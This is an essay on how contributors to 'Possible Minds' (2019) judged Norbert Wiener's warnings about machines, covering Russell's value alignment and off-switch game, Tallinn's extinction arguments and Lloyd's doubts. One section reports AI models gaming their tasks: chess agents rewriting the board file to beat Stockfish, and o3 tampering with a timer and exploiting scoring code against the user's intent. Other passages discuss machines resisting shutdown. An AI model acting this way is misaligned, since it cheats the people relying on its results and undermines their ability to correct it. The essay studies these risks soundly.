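# Is Norbert Wiener a good guide to AI risk? The disagreement in "Possible Minds" (2019)

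## What Wiener warned of, and why Brockman built a book on it

In 2019 the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, a collection of twenty-five essays on artificial intelligence. The contributors included physicists, computer scientists, psychologists and historians of science. Brockman gave them a common starting point, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book about machines and society by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener warned in it that automatic machines could do great harm, and the contributors disagreed about how far to trust him. Some read him as the first person to state the danger of machines that pursue the wrong purposes. Others thought that his science had misled him, or that the danger came far more from people and institutions than from machines. They disagreed partly because Wiener gave several warnings and his book exists in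 two rather different editions.

### Wiener, feedback and cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point at where the aeroplane will be, and the pilot is swerving in the meantime. Wiener used statistics to find the aim with the best chance of a hit, given the aeroplane's track so far and all the paths it might take next. The Wiener–Bigelow system was never used in combat. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who knew Wiener, recounts in The New York Review of Books that the US Army chose a simpler design from Bell Laboratories because it could have it sooner.

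The theory lasted longer. Wiener set it out in *Cybernetics* (1948) as a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, switches on the heating if the room is colder than the setting, and then measures again to decide whether to keep heating. It needs no model of the weather or of open windows, because it corrects the temperature whatever caused the change. Wiener saw the same loop in people, who adjust their voices by hearing themselves speak, and he later looked for it in whole societies.

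By then he had broken with the military. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki outraged him, and in January 1947 he published an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly* refusing to give an aircraft company his wartime work on control, which it wanted for guided missiles. *The Human Use of Human Beings* came three years later. It retold *Cybernetics* for general readers, leaving out the mathematics and saying much more about politics.

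### The warnings

In the last decade of his life, Wiener spoke most about work. In his chapter on the "second industrial revolution", he compared the automatic machine to a slave and argued that anyone whose labour competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's terms. He also expected industrialists to insist that the new machines were a matter for investors, not the government. He had been harsher in a 1949 essay for *The New York Times*, which never ran it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes from the surviving draft, in which Wiener foresaw factories "substantially without employees" and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". But he also thought that automation, if used intelligently, could spare poor countries the horrors of nineteenth-century industrialisation.

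The other two warnings appear close together in the next chapter, and both arise from a discussion of chess-playing machines. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, had suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that judged military situations. Wiener took the suggestion seriously. He then quoted, over more than two pages, a review of *Cybernetics* by Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle had published the review in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, as Mathieu Triclot (2010) recounts in *La machine à gouverner*. Wiener took the phrase "machine à gouverner", or governing machine, from this review.

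Dubarle argued that human affairs, such as markets and the movement of opinion, show statistical regularities. A machine could collect the data, add what psychologists know of the average person, and work out what a population would probably do next. He took Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor as evidence that such forecasting was possible in principle. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game, and it could offer every other player a choice between ruin and "planned co-operation" without using violence. The one large obstacle he saw was that people react to the results of the game, so its rules keep changing. His example was the Gallup Poll's failure in the 1948 US election. He thought the predictions would hold steady only if a skilled player kept the masses ignorant, or if everyone willingly left the decisions to a privileged few.

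Wiener shared the alarm, but he thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use the governing machine to control everyone else. The machine itself was far too crude for there to be "any danger that it may achieve autonomous control over humanity". Rulers might not even need the machine, because they could govern by political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing this, with planners who applied game theory to war and propaganda.

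A few pages later he turned to folklore. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and lets out an angry genie. Wiener compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the paw, because it carries out its instructions completely literally. A machine that can learn, he thought, is more like the genie, and "will in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have decided, or in a way we would accept.

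Wiener had already given a technical reason for this in his discussion of the chess machine. He distinguished a learning machine's "preferences", which experience can alter, from its "constraints", which the designer fixes permanently. If the designer does not build in the rules of chess as constraints, the machine may switch "without notice" from playing chess to a different task. This worry is more specific than the one in the fairy tales. Wiener returned to learning machines in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a paper in *Science*.

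The passage in which Wiener denies that the governing machine could take control begins on page 180 of the 1954 edition, and the one about the genie is on page 185. The two are compatible, though readers can quote the first to argue that he saw people as the danger and the second to argue that he saw machines as the danger. The first is about a crude machine in the hands of a ruler who gets exactly what he wants, and Wiener limited his denial to the present by writing that the machine's weakness "saves us so far". The second is about an owner who hands over a decision and gets something he did not want. In both cases, Wiener's advice was that people must know what they want and keep the responsibility for choosing it. He called this "know-what", and thought that Americans had much less of it than know-how.

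Wiener also blurred the line between the two dangers. He wrote that an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine too, whatever its parts are made of. Armies, bureaus and corporations could be genies as much as steel machines could. The passage leads straight to his most quoted lines, in which he warns that little time is left and that "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door".

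### Two editions

Those lines appear in the revised 1954 edition, which most later readers know. According to the publisher's description of *Possible Minds*, Wiener's book ends with them. In that edition, however, they end the tenth chapter, and one more chapter follows, on language and the scientist's need for an open mind.

The first edition, published in 1950, was angrier than the 1954 revision. In it, Wiener announced that he was devoting the book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". He had in mind organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he ascribed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. In his technical terms, such organisations have cut off their feedback. In the 1954 preface, he instead described the book as being about the effect of statistical physics on modern life. Steve Heims, a biographer of Wiener, compared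 the two editions in his introduction to the 1989 reprint. He found several chapters essentially unchanged and the argument tighter, but he missed the bluntness of the first edition.

Brockman puts the loss more strongly. The revision drops the original final chapter, "Voices of Rigidity", including a line he thinks is more relevant now than when Wiener wrote it: "We must cease to kiss the whip that lashes us." The historian George Dyson, Freeman's son, found the prediction of a "threatening new Fascism dependent on the machine à gouverner" in the 1950 edition. The attack on American generals and "merchant princes" for admiring Soviet propaganda is also from that edition. Some of the final chapter survived, though. Heims notes that both editions end by comparing the Catholic Church with the Communist Party. Wiener or his publisher largely took out the criticism of America but kept a long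 discussion of the governing machine.

We can only guess why the book became milder. Brockman says that Wiener's peers pressured him. Heims points to the publisher, Wiener's other projects and the times. The security hearings against J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, took place in 1954. Mark Stahlman, who calls Wiener his godfather, argued in a mailing-list post, *cybernetics and the Internet* (2006), that Wiener had given up on warning anyone. Wiener's later writing is evidence against this. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of in both books had "risen well above the horizon", and in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

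### Brockman's reasons

Brockman came to Wiener through the New York art world. In 1966 the composer John Cage invited him and a few other young people to a series of dinners to discuss media and communication, and at one of them Cage gave him a copy of *Cybernetics*. The next year Brockman spent two days annotating that copy with Stewart Brand, who was then preparing the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Brockman also owned a first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, but he did not read it until the spring of 2016. That September he gathered some of the future contributors in Washington, Connecticut. Dinners and discussions in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed.

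In his introduction, Brockman says that Wiener's prescience shocked him. His evidence is mostly about power and money. Wiener had feared the runaway commercial exploitation of the new technologies, and Brockman writes that by 2019 the founders of the dominant technology companies held the power and had fortunes of $65 billion to $130 billion. But Brockman also asks whether people will be able to control a self-improving AI, which he treats as part of the same warning. He quotes George Dyson's view that Wiener feared people being treated like machines, not machines becoming like people. The introduction therefore contains both of the readings that later divided the contributors, and Brockman does not choose between them.

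Brockman gives two main reasons why AI researchers forgot Wiener. Wiener's book conflicted with the hopes of colleagues who wanted to commercialise the technology, among them Shannon and the mathematician John von Neumann. And John McCarthy, a founder of the field, disliked Wiener, refused to use the word "cybernetics" and coined "artificial intelligence" in its place. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced Bayesian networks and one of the contributors, told Brockman that Wiener had created the excitement about intelligent machines but then lost the next generation, who wanted to talk about programs and memory and found his metaphors of feedback circuits "too old, passé". MIT Technology Review adds another cause: Wiener's opposition to military influence on science estranged him from many colleagues and from the development of computers. Personal dislike and old metaphors would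 explain why researchers dropped his vocabulary, but they aren't evidence that anyone had examined his warnings and found them mistaken.

### The commission and its reception

Brockman says he let each essayist decide whether to mention Wiener at all, though reviewers tended to assume that he had set Wiener as the topic. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, in an extract reprinted on Brockman's website as *Possible Minds* (2019), said he asked the essayists to "riff off" Wiener's 1950 book. Brockman chose twenty-five lines to represent the essays on the contents page, and only those from the physicist Seth Lloyd, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the historian David Kaiser name Wiener. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's line is about what programmers can learn from children, and the physicist David Deutsch's is about misconceptions of human thinking.

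Brockman's advisers had hoped for more. The computer designer Danny Hillis wanted people in AI to see that they were unknowingly "executing" Wiener's "road map". The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted Wiener as "the ghost at the banquet", a source of unsettling ideas. Freeman Dyson thought that Wiener "got almost everything right" and was curious what Brockman's "bunch of wizards" would do with him. Three lines on the contents page name Wiener. Two of them criticise him, Lloyd's for extending cybernetics to human beings and Kaiser's for his idea of information.

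Kirkus Reviews found that most contributors "nod respectfully" to Wiener, which suggests that his influence on them was modest. *Foreign Affairs* called the collection "a fascinating map of AI's likely future", a line reprinted by Edge (2019), Brockman's site. In the headline of *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), Vox said that the experts' failure to agree "could be a problem". Edge reprinted that headline too.

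In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, the philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) judged the collection by Wiener's own standard and was disappointed. He had found more thoughtful treatments of Wiener's concerns elsewhere, and he regretted that Brockman had not made political economy a priority in choosing authors. Selinger reads Wiener as a critic of corporations and the military, so he had little patience with essays about runaway superintelligence. But his complaint about the last chapter holds on any reading of Wiener. Brockman gave that chapter to Stephen Wolfram, the founder of a software company, who expects that AIs will suggest what people should do and that people will mostly go along because the advice will be better than their own. Wiener had warned that modern Americans would accept the machine's decisions "without too much inquiry" into the principles behind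 them.

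## Russell and Tallinn: the warning about machines' purposes is the one that matters

Two contributors to *Possible Minds* thought the warning about the genie was the most important part of Wiener's book. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has since given much of his fortune to groups that try to prevent human extinction. Both fear machines that pursue the wrong purpose too well for anyone to stop them. The physicist Max Tegmark, another contributor, agrees that the danger lies in machines' competence rather than malice. But Russell and Tallinn disagree about how much of this Wiener saw.

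Russell begins *The Purpose Put into the Machine* by conceding that Wiener thought the machines of the near future too weak to rule and feared the elites who would use them. Looking further ahead, Wiener saw how hard it would be to specify the right objective for a highly capable machine. Russell calls the loss of human control the most significant of Wiener's issues "to the AI researcher", which is a narrower claim than saying it mattered most to Wiener. He finds the clearest statement of the problem in Wiener's 1960 paper in *Science*.

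### The 1960 paper

Wiener had made the basic point as early as 1949, in an essay that *The New York Times* never ran. As Freethink quotes it, he wrote that machines will do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". By 1960 he could also cite a program that had learned to play checkers (draughts) and outdone its maker. Wiener's paper credits only IBM, but Russell identifies the program as the one Arthur Samuel wrote there.

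Wiener explained that such a program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a weight. To learn, it stops playing from time to time and works out from the record of past games which weights would have fitted the won games best. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that these machines had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

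By "escaped" Wiener meant that a machine can finish its task long before people understand what it is doing, not that it rebels. He conceded that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but they may need years to do so. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working off-switch and not know when to use it. In Wiener's everyday example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

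His other example was nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what people want for their country, the machine may win on points with a policy that destroys the country.

Wiener concluded from these cases that we had better be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", the sentence that gives Russell his title. When Russell quotes it, he leaves out Wiener's condition that the machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the information to step in before it is complete. For Wiener, a wrong purpose became a disaster when feedback to the human operator also failed. A slow bottle factory with a badly chosen target would only be a nuisance. Russell needs a different reason why people could not simply correct the machine, and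 he finds it in the machine's incentives.

In *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), the historian Hong treats Wiener's paper as the symbolic beginning of a new view of people and machines. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, so Wiener's audience had its own reasons to worry.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

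Samuel knew his program far better than Wiener did, and he was right that it wanted nothing. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory has none, and it ruins its owner by following the owner's instructions. Wiener had already begun his paper by rejecting the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, because people inferred from it that they could always interfere. Samuel put in the rule for adjusting the weights, but he did not choose the weights the program used to beat him. He concedes the important point when he allows for "subsidiary intentions", since a harmful step can follow correctly from a harmless goal.

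Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's late concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That is a fair criticism of Wiener's comparison of machines to clever slaves, though a badly chosen objective is exactly such a shortcoming. Samuel's judgement was reasonable for the computers of 1981, but they could hardly test Wiener's warning, which was about what would happen as machines learned more and acted faster.

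### From a wrong objective to a machine that resists

Russell calls this difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but then found he could not eat gold. Avoiding his mistake is called value alignment, which means making a machine's objective match what people really want. Russell complains that AI researchers, like economists and control theorists, have always studied how to achieve objectives and have said little about how to choose them.

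The harm comes from whatever the objective omits. Suppose someone tells a very capable system to make the oceans less acidic, and the objective does not mention oxygen. The system then gives oxygen a weight of zero, so it will use up another tonne whenever doing so removes a trace more acid. It may go on until the atmosphere has no oxygen left. A person would think this trade insane, but only because people care about breathing. Russell therefore expects an optimiser to push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values.

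Russell later found a more familiar example. Tallinn, who had read a draft of Russell's next book, described it in a 2019 interview, Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. Facebook's software selects posts to win clicks, and people with more radical views click more readily on advertising. The software can therefore win more clicks by making readers more radical, as well as by changing which posts they see. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but Tallinn offered no measurement of how far Facebook had radicalised anyone.

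To explain why people could not just turn such a system off, Russell borrows an argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A machine with almost any objective will do worse at it once switched off, and a sufficiently capable machine will take this into account. Staying on therefore becomes one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, even if the machine has no survival instinct. Wiener came nearest to this when he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", but he argued from the example of Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters and did not derive the point from the machine's objective.

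Many of Russell's colleagues replied that a machine clever enough to cause such trouble would be clever enough to see that it shouldn't, and Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in his essay in the same book. Russell answers that a machine's goals don't follow from its knowledge. Nobody can work out from a chessboard and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. A machine might understand that people object to its plan and still have no reason to drop it.

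### Harriet, Robby and the paper clips

Russell's remedy is to have machines try to satisfy human preferences instead of fixed objectives. The machine should remain uncertain what those preferences are and treat people's behavior as evidence about them. He calls the formal version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows.

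In his example, Harriet likes paper clips and staples. Her happiness with *p* clips and *s* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Her true θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Robby the robot's goal is to make her happy, but it does not know θ and treats every value as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two clips, two staples or one of each. Robby then makes ninety clips, ninety staples or fifty of each.

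If Harriet considers only her own move, she should make two staples, which are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, against 1.00 for one of each. But anyone with a θ below 0.5 would do the same, so Robby would learn only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. His average estimate would be 0.25, so he would value ninety staples at 67.5 and make them. They are worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to Harriet, while fifty of each would have been worth 50.

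So Harriet does better to make one of each. Fifty of each is the best outcome for anyone whose θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and such a person can signal this by making one of each. Robby now estimates θ at 0.5. Ninety of either item looks worth 45 to him, so he makes fifty of each. Harriet has given up 0.02 on her own move and gained 4.1 on his. Robby still doesn't know her exact preference, but he knows enough to serve it. Harriet taught him deliberately, and she had reason to do so only because she knew he was watching and unsure what she preferred.

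The same uncertainty gives a robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Robby might have a plan that he thinks is equally likely to raise Harriet's happiness by 10 units or lower it by 10. If he goes ahead regardless, the expected gain is 0, the same as if he shuts down. If he lets Harriet decide, she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected gain is 5. This advantage depends on his doubt, because a robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by letting her decide, and if she sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it expects to do worse.

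Russell admits several difficulties. People are irrational and weak-willed, so what they do is poor evidence of what they want. A robot watching a chess game, for example, must not conclude that the loser was trying to lose. Learning from such behaviour would take much better models of human thinking than anyone had. People's preferences also conflict, and the robot would have to settle disputes that philosophers have failed to settle for millennia. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and Russell suggests giving those preferences no weight, which is a moral decision the designer would have to make in advance.

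The example also has a limitation that Russell does not discuss there. Robby is programmed to assume that Harriet cares only about clips and staples, so he has just one number left to learn. If she also cared about the carpet, his formula would give it a weight of zero, and he would disregard it, like an ordinary optimiser whose objective left it out. Designers would therefore have to make the machine uncertain about which things matter as well as how much they matter. Russell still hopes for "provably beneficial" machines, but the historian George Dyson, whose essay directly follows his in the book, calls provably good AI a myth.

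### Cheating at chess

In 2019 the examples were mostly fables and thought experiments, but by 2025 researchers could observe the problem directly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. The models played through a command line that also gave them access to the file recording the board position, and some rewrote the file to put Stockfish in a losing position. *Time* reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11 per cent, with no hint from the researchers. Wiener described almost exactly this when he warned about a chess machine whose designer has not fixed the rules as constraints.

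The evaluation group METR found the same thing in more practical work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it described giving OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks that were scored automatically. In one case, METR asked o3 to make a program faster, and it tampered with the timer instead. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 per cent, but on a larger and more varied set it did so in fewer than 1 per cent. METR thought the gap might arise because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

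METR then asked o3 whether the user had intended such behaviour, and o3 answered no all ten times. This bears directly on Russell's dispute with his colleagues, because the model could state the user's purpose correctly and had pursued the score anyway. The studies don't support the rest of his argument in the same way. None of these models was trying to avoid being switched off, and the researchers found the cheating by reading the records afterwards, so human feedback still worked. Developers had also replaced all three models by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

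Current training only partly resembles Russell's proposal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They adjust the language model until its answers score well. The purpose comes from human choices, as Russell wanted. He was also right that machines would learn a great deal about what people like from the huge written record of human life. But the training treats the predicted score as the goal itself and maximizes it. Developers also train models on automatic scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, and these objectives are as fixed as the bottle factory's.

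That is closer to what Russell called in 2019 "how not to do it". In his bad example, a person regularly gives the machine a number for good behaviour and the machine maximises the total. The best strategy for a powerful enough machine is then to seize control of the person and force them to give high numbers. Tampering with a timer is a small, harmless version of the same strategy. A model today may well ask a user what he meant, but it does so because training has made that a habit, not because it calculates, as Robby does, that its doubt about the goal makes the human's answer valuable.

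### Tallinn's dissidents

In *Dissident Messages*, Tallinn recalls growing up in Soviet Estonia, where a few dissidents said openly that the occupation was illegitimate and had to end. Artists and writers took up the message, then party officials, and at each step people with more to lose watered it down, but the blunt version eventually won. He thinks the warning about AI is following the same path, and he placed it at the stage the Estonian message had reached in about 1988, when a person could raise the occupation without ruining their career but still had to hedge.

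The comparison helps explain why so many experts put their worries mildly and why companies that profit from AI dismiss them, but it can't show that the warning is true. Tallinn chose the Estonian case knowing that the dissidents had turned out to be right, and other people who defied respectable opinion have been wrong.

Tallinn heard the message from the blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he met in California in 2009. He discovered only later that the founders of computing had already said much of it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines "to take control" at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. By Tallinn's count, Wiener alluded to the problem of control about six times in *The Human Use of Human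 Beings*. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of AI risks that Russell wrote with Andrew Critch, credits Wiener with the problem of machines' purposes, citing his 1960 paper, and Good with the idea of rapid self-improvement.

Tallinn is also more critical of Wiener than Russell is. He says Wiener warned mainly of social risks from careless or malicious use of automated decisions, and therefore badly understated what was at stake. Of Wiener's works, Tallinn discusses only the 1950 book, and his criticism of it has some merit. But the 1960 paper describes a machine that sacrifices a nation to win a game, and Russell's reading fits that paper better.

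Tallinn took from Yudkowsky the message that continued progress in AI can start "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". His own argument is that human brains have shaped the future for a hundred thousand years, and that a machine that plans better than people will end that period. Evolution lost control of the future in a similar way after it produced humans. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, including air at roughly room temperature and a pressure of about 100 kilopascals, which machines don't need. A superintelligence would prioritize efficient computing, for which the Earth's present environment is almost certainly not ideal, so it might cool the planet. Tallinn therefore sees AI as above all an environmental risk, and Wiener never made any such argument.

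It extends Russell's oxygen example to a whole planet, and it shows how a machine could cause extinction without any hostility. To show that extinction is likely, one must also assume that someone will build such a machine before anyone knows how to give it the right aims. Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, that unaligned AI is very plausibly easier to build than aligned AI. If so, a civilisation only just clever enough to build either will probably build the unaligned one. This is a reasonable guess about a technology that nobody had yet built.

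His appeal to expert opinion is weaker. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which 40 per cent of AI researchers called the risks of advanced AI an important problem, or one of the most important, in their field. He asks the reader to imagine an aeroplane on which 40 per cent of experts believe there is a bomb. But a researcher can think a problem important without expecting it to kill anyone. In the same survey the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Passengers would still refuse to fly at that level of risk, but it is much lower than "will likely kill everyone" implies.

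Tallinn's emphasis has since moved from the machine's purpose to its independence. In 2019 he told Palladium that one likely way out was to program an AI to work out what we want, which is close to Russell's proposal. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he made the simpler request that there be no self-sustaining AI. He means AI that can build and maintain its own infrastructure without human help. He said that people can shut AI down today only because it still depends on them, and he compared a self-sustaining system to COVID, which kept spreading after governments tried to stop it.

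He was wary of detailed scenarios, because every added detail makes a story less likely. In the one he did give, companies replace their workers with AI, and eventually their chief executives, because people are slower. The economy turns towards serving machines, and data centres outcompete farms for land. Wiener had said that a corporation which uses people as cogs is itself a machine, in a passage Tallinn quoted in 2019. In the newer scenario, no AI escapes or rebels, and such corporations do most of the damage while only trying to keep up with their rivals.

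Tallinn was an early investor in two of those rivals, DeepMind and Anthropic. He estimated that roughly $1 trillion a year is spent on AI and less than $1 billion on safety research, though he warned that the two are hard to separate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in the most advanced development, which did not happen. In 2025 it started a statement that nobody should rush to build superintelligence without wide agreement from scientists and the public. With little progress in Washington, Tallinn now wants to build popular demand for rules. He took some hope from Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which he called the first serious counterexample to his view that the companies would not restrain themselves. He also noted that the world, with perhaps a few exceptions, decided against human cloning, though companies could presumably have made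 it profitable.

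## Lloyd, Kaiser and Brooks: Wiener misjudged computers and information

Russell and Tallinn could largely set aside Wiener's science, because a badly chosen purpose is dangerous however the machine works. Three contributors from MIT, where Wiener had taught, thought the science mattered. Seth Lloyd designs quantum computers, David Kaiser is a physicist and historian, and Rodney Brooks builds robots. All three argued that Wiener had misunderstood computers or information, but they disagreed about whether his mistakes should make people more or less worried.

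### What Lloyd counts for and against Wiener

Lloyd, in *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, calls Wiener's book "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He thinks Wiener was right that organisms, brains and societies consist of feedback loops that exchange information, and that they become unstable when the loops break. Wiener also helped bring Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to MIT, where they did pioneering work on artificial neural networks. Lloyd draws a direct line from that work to deep learning, in which large networks of this kind learn from examples.

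But Lloyd lists several of Wiener's failed forecasts. Wiener expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to only tens of thousands. He thought a chess program would look only two or three moves ahead, but within half a century a computer had beaten the world champion. Lloyd excuses him, saying that nobody had yet invented the transistor, though Bell Laboratories had demonstrated one in December 1947. Wiener also thought that artificial limbs that exchange signals with the wearer's nerves were imminent, but seventy years later they were still at a very early stage. Lloyd is harshest about Wiener's attempt to apply cybernetics to law, language and government, which he calls an almost complete failure.

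One item on Lloyd's list is doubtful. He says Wiener predicted that people would soon cede control of society to a cybernetic AI that would wreak havoc, but Wiener thought the governing machine was far too crude for that.

Lloyd also argues that Wiener's emphasis on control kept him from imagining a world in which innovation comes from below. Neil Gershenfeld, another contributor from MIT, made a similar complaint when the group met in Connecticut. Gershenfeld, who runs a network of small workshops where people can make almost anything with digital tools, said Wiener had missed how much automation can empower people who have access to it.

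A blogger who reposted the Slate version of Lloyd's essay, *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, wondered whether Lloyd had misunderstood what Wiener meant by "control". This is a good objection. Lloyd himself notes that "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for helmsman, and a helmsman steers by watching where the boat goes and correcting its course. Wiener used "control" in this broad sense when he wrote that communication and control belong to "the essence of man's inner life" as well as to society. He objected to organisations run entirely from above because they cut off their own feedback, which is partly why Steven Pinker reads him as a defender of the open society. Lloyd is still right that Wiener did not foresee millions of people writing and sharing programs on their own machines, but Wiener's mistake about the price of computers is enough to explain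 that.

### From failed forecasts to the singularity

Lloyd uses Wiener's record to cast doubt on the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine progress becomes too fast for people to follow or steer. He attributes the idea to John von Neumann, who extrapolated from the exponential improvement of technology in the 1950s. Lloyd argues that if someone as well informed as Wiener could be so wrong, we should be skeptical of such forecasts. He also cites the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

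But Wiener's biggest errors were underestimates. He admitted in the second edition of *Cybernetics* that the first had "barely forecast" the automatic machines that had since arrived, and by then he was more worried about seeming trite. Simon, by contrast, overestimated. Together they show that experts forecast technology badly, which is a reason for wide uncertainty and counts just as much against confident reassurance. Lloyd (2019) offered such reassurance in *Communal Intelligence*, an October 2019 talk that Edge published, saying that there would be no singularity and that it would be "centuries" before a malign AI capable of taking over might exist. His own experience of quantum computing should have made him more cautious, since he writes that the steps he expects to be easy often turn out to be impossible, and vice versa.

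Lloyd has better arguments than Wiener's record. One is that no exponential growth lasts forever. Processor speeds stopped rising in about 2003 because faster chips would have melted, and transistors are now so small that electrons leak through them. Lloyd compares this to an atomic explosion, which grows exponentially only until the fuel runs out. But an explosion can destroy a city before then, so a limit on growth doesn't rule out great harm. Lloyd also concedes that raw computing power will probably match the brain's before growth stops.

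Lloyd also argues that more computing power does not automatically bring better programs, and he thinks Microsoft Word has been getting worse since 1995. He denies that computers will rapidly improve themselves once they help design their own software. Learning machines, he says, need many examples and often a teacher, so their education is "as hard and slow" as a teenager's.

After Lloyd's talk, the philosopher David Chalmers put to him the case that AI could improve itself until it reached superintelligence. On this argument, once machines are slightly better than people at most things, they will also be slightly better at building AI. They can then build a system slightly better than themselves, and that system can do the same.

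Whether this loop runs away depends on how quickly each step becomes harder. Suppose the first new generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Then any number of generations fits into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. If every generation takes twelve months, progress is steady, and if each takes longer than the last, progress slows down. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied to Chalmers that improvement can level off and that progress on some problems may be very slow. Danny Hillis objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine could be incredibly smart and still be unable to build a smart machine. Chalmers replied that the outcome need not be inevitable to matter, and that even a 10 per cent chance would be interesting. This seems right, and Lloyd's arguments do not bring the chance close to zero.

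### Kaiser and the two meanings of information

Kaiser, in *"Information" for Wiener, for Shannon, and for Us*, thinks that Wiener borrowed Claude Shannon's theory of information without fully accepting it. Shannon wanted to measure how much a telephone or telegraph line could carry. Engineers have to design the line before they know which messages people will send, so Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), considered only the set of possible messages and the probability of each. His measure, in bits, is

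H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of a message and the sum runs over all the possible messages. A fair coin has two results, each with a probability of 0.5, so H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, H is about 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. Anyone could guess heads and usually be right, so on average the result removes less uncertainty.

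Meaning plays no part in the calculation. A fair coin toss carries one bit whether it's used to decide who buys lunch or to decide if a country goes to war. The mathematician Warren Weaver, who explained the theory to a wider public, points out in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. Nonsense can even carry more. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what we write, so random letters carry roughly twice as many bits each as the letters of a sensible sentence.

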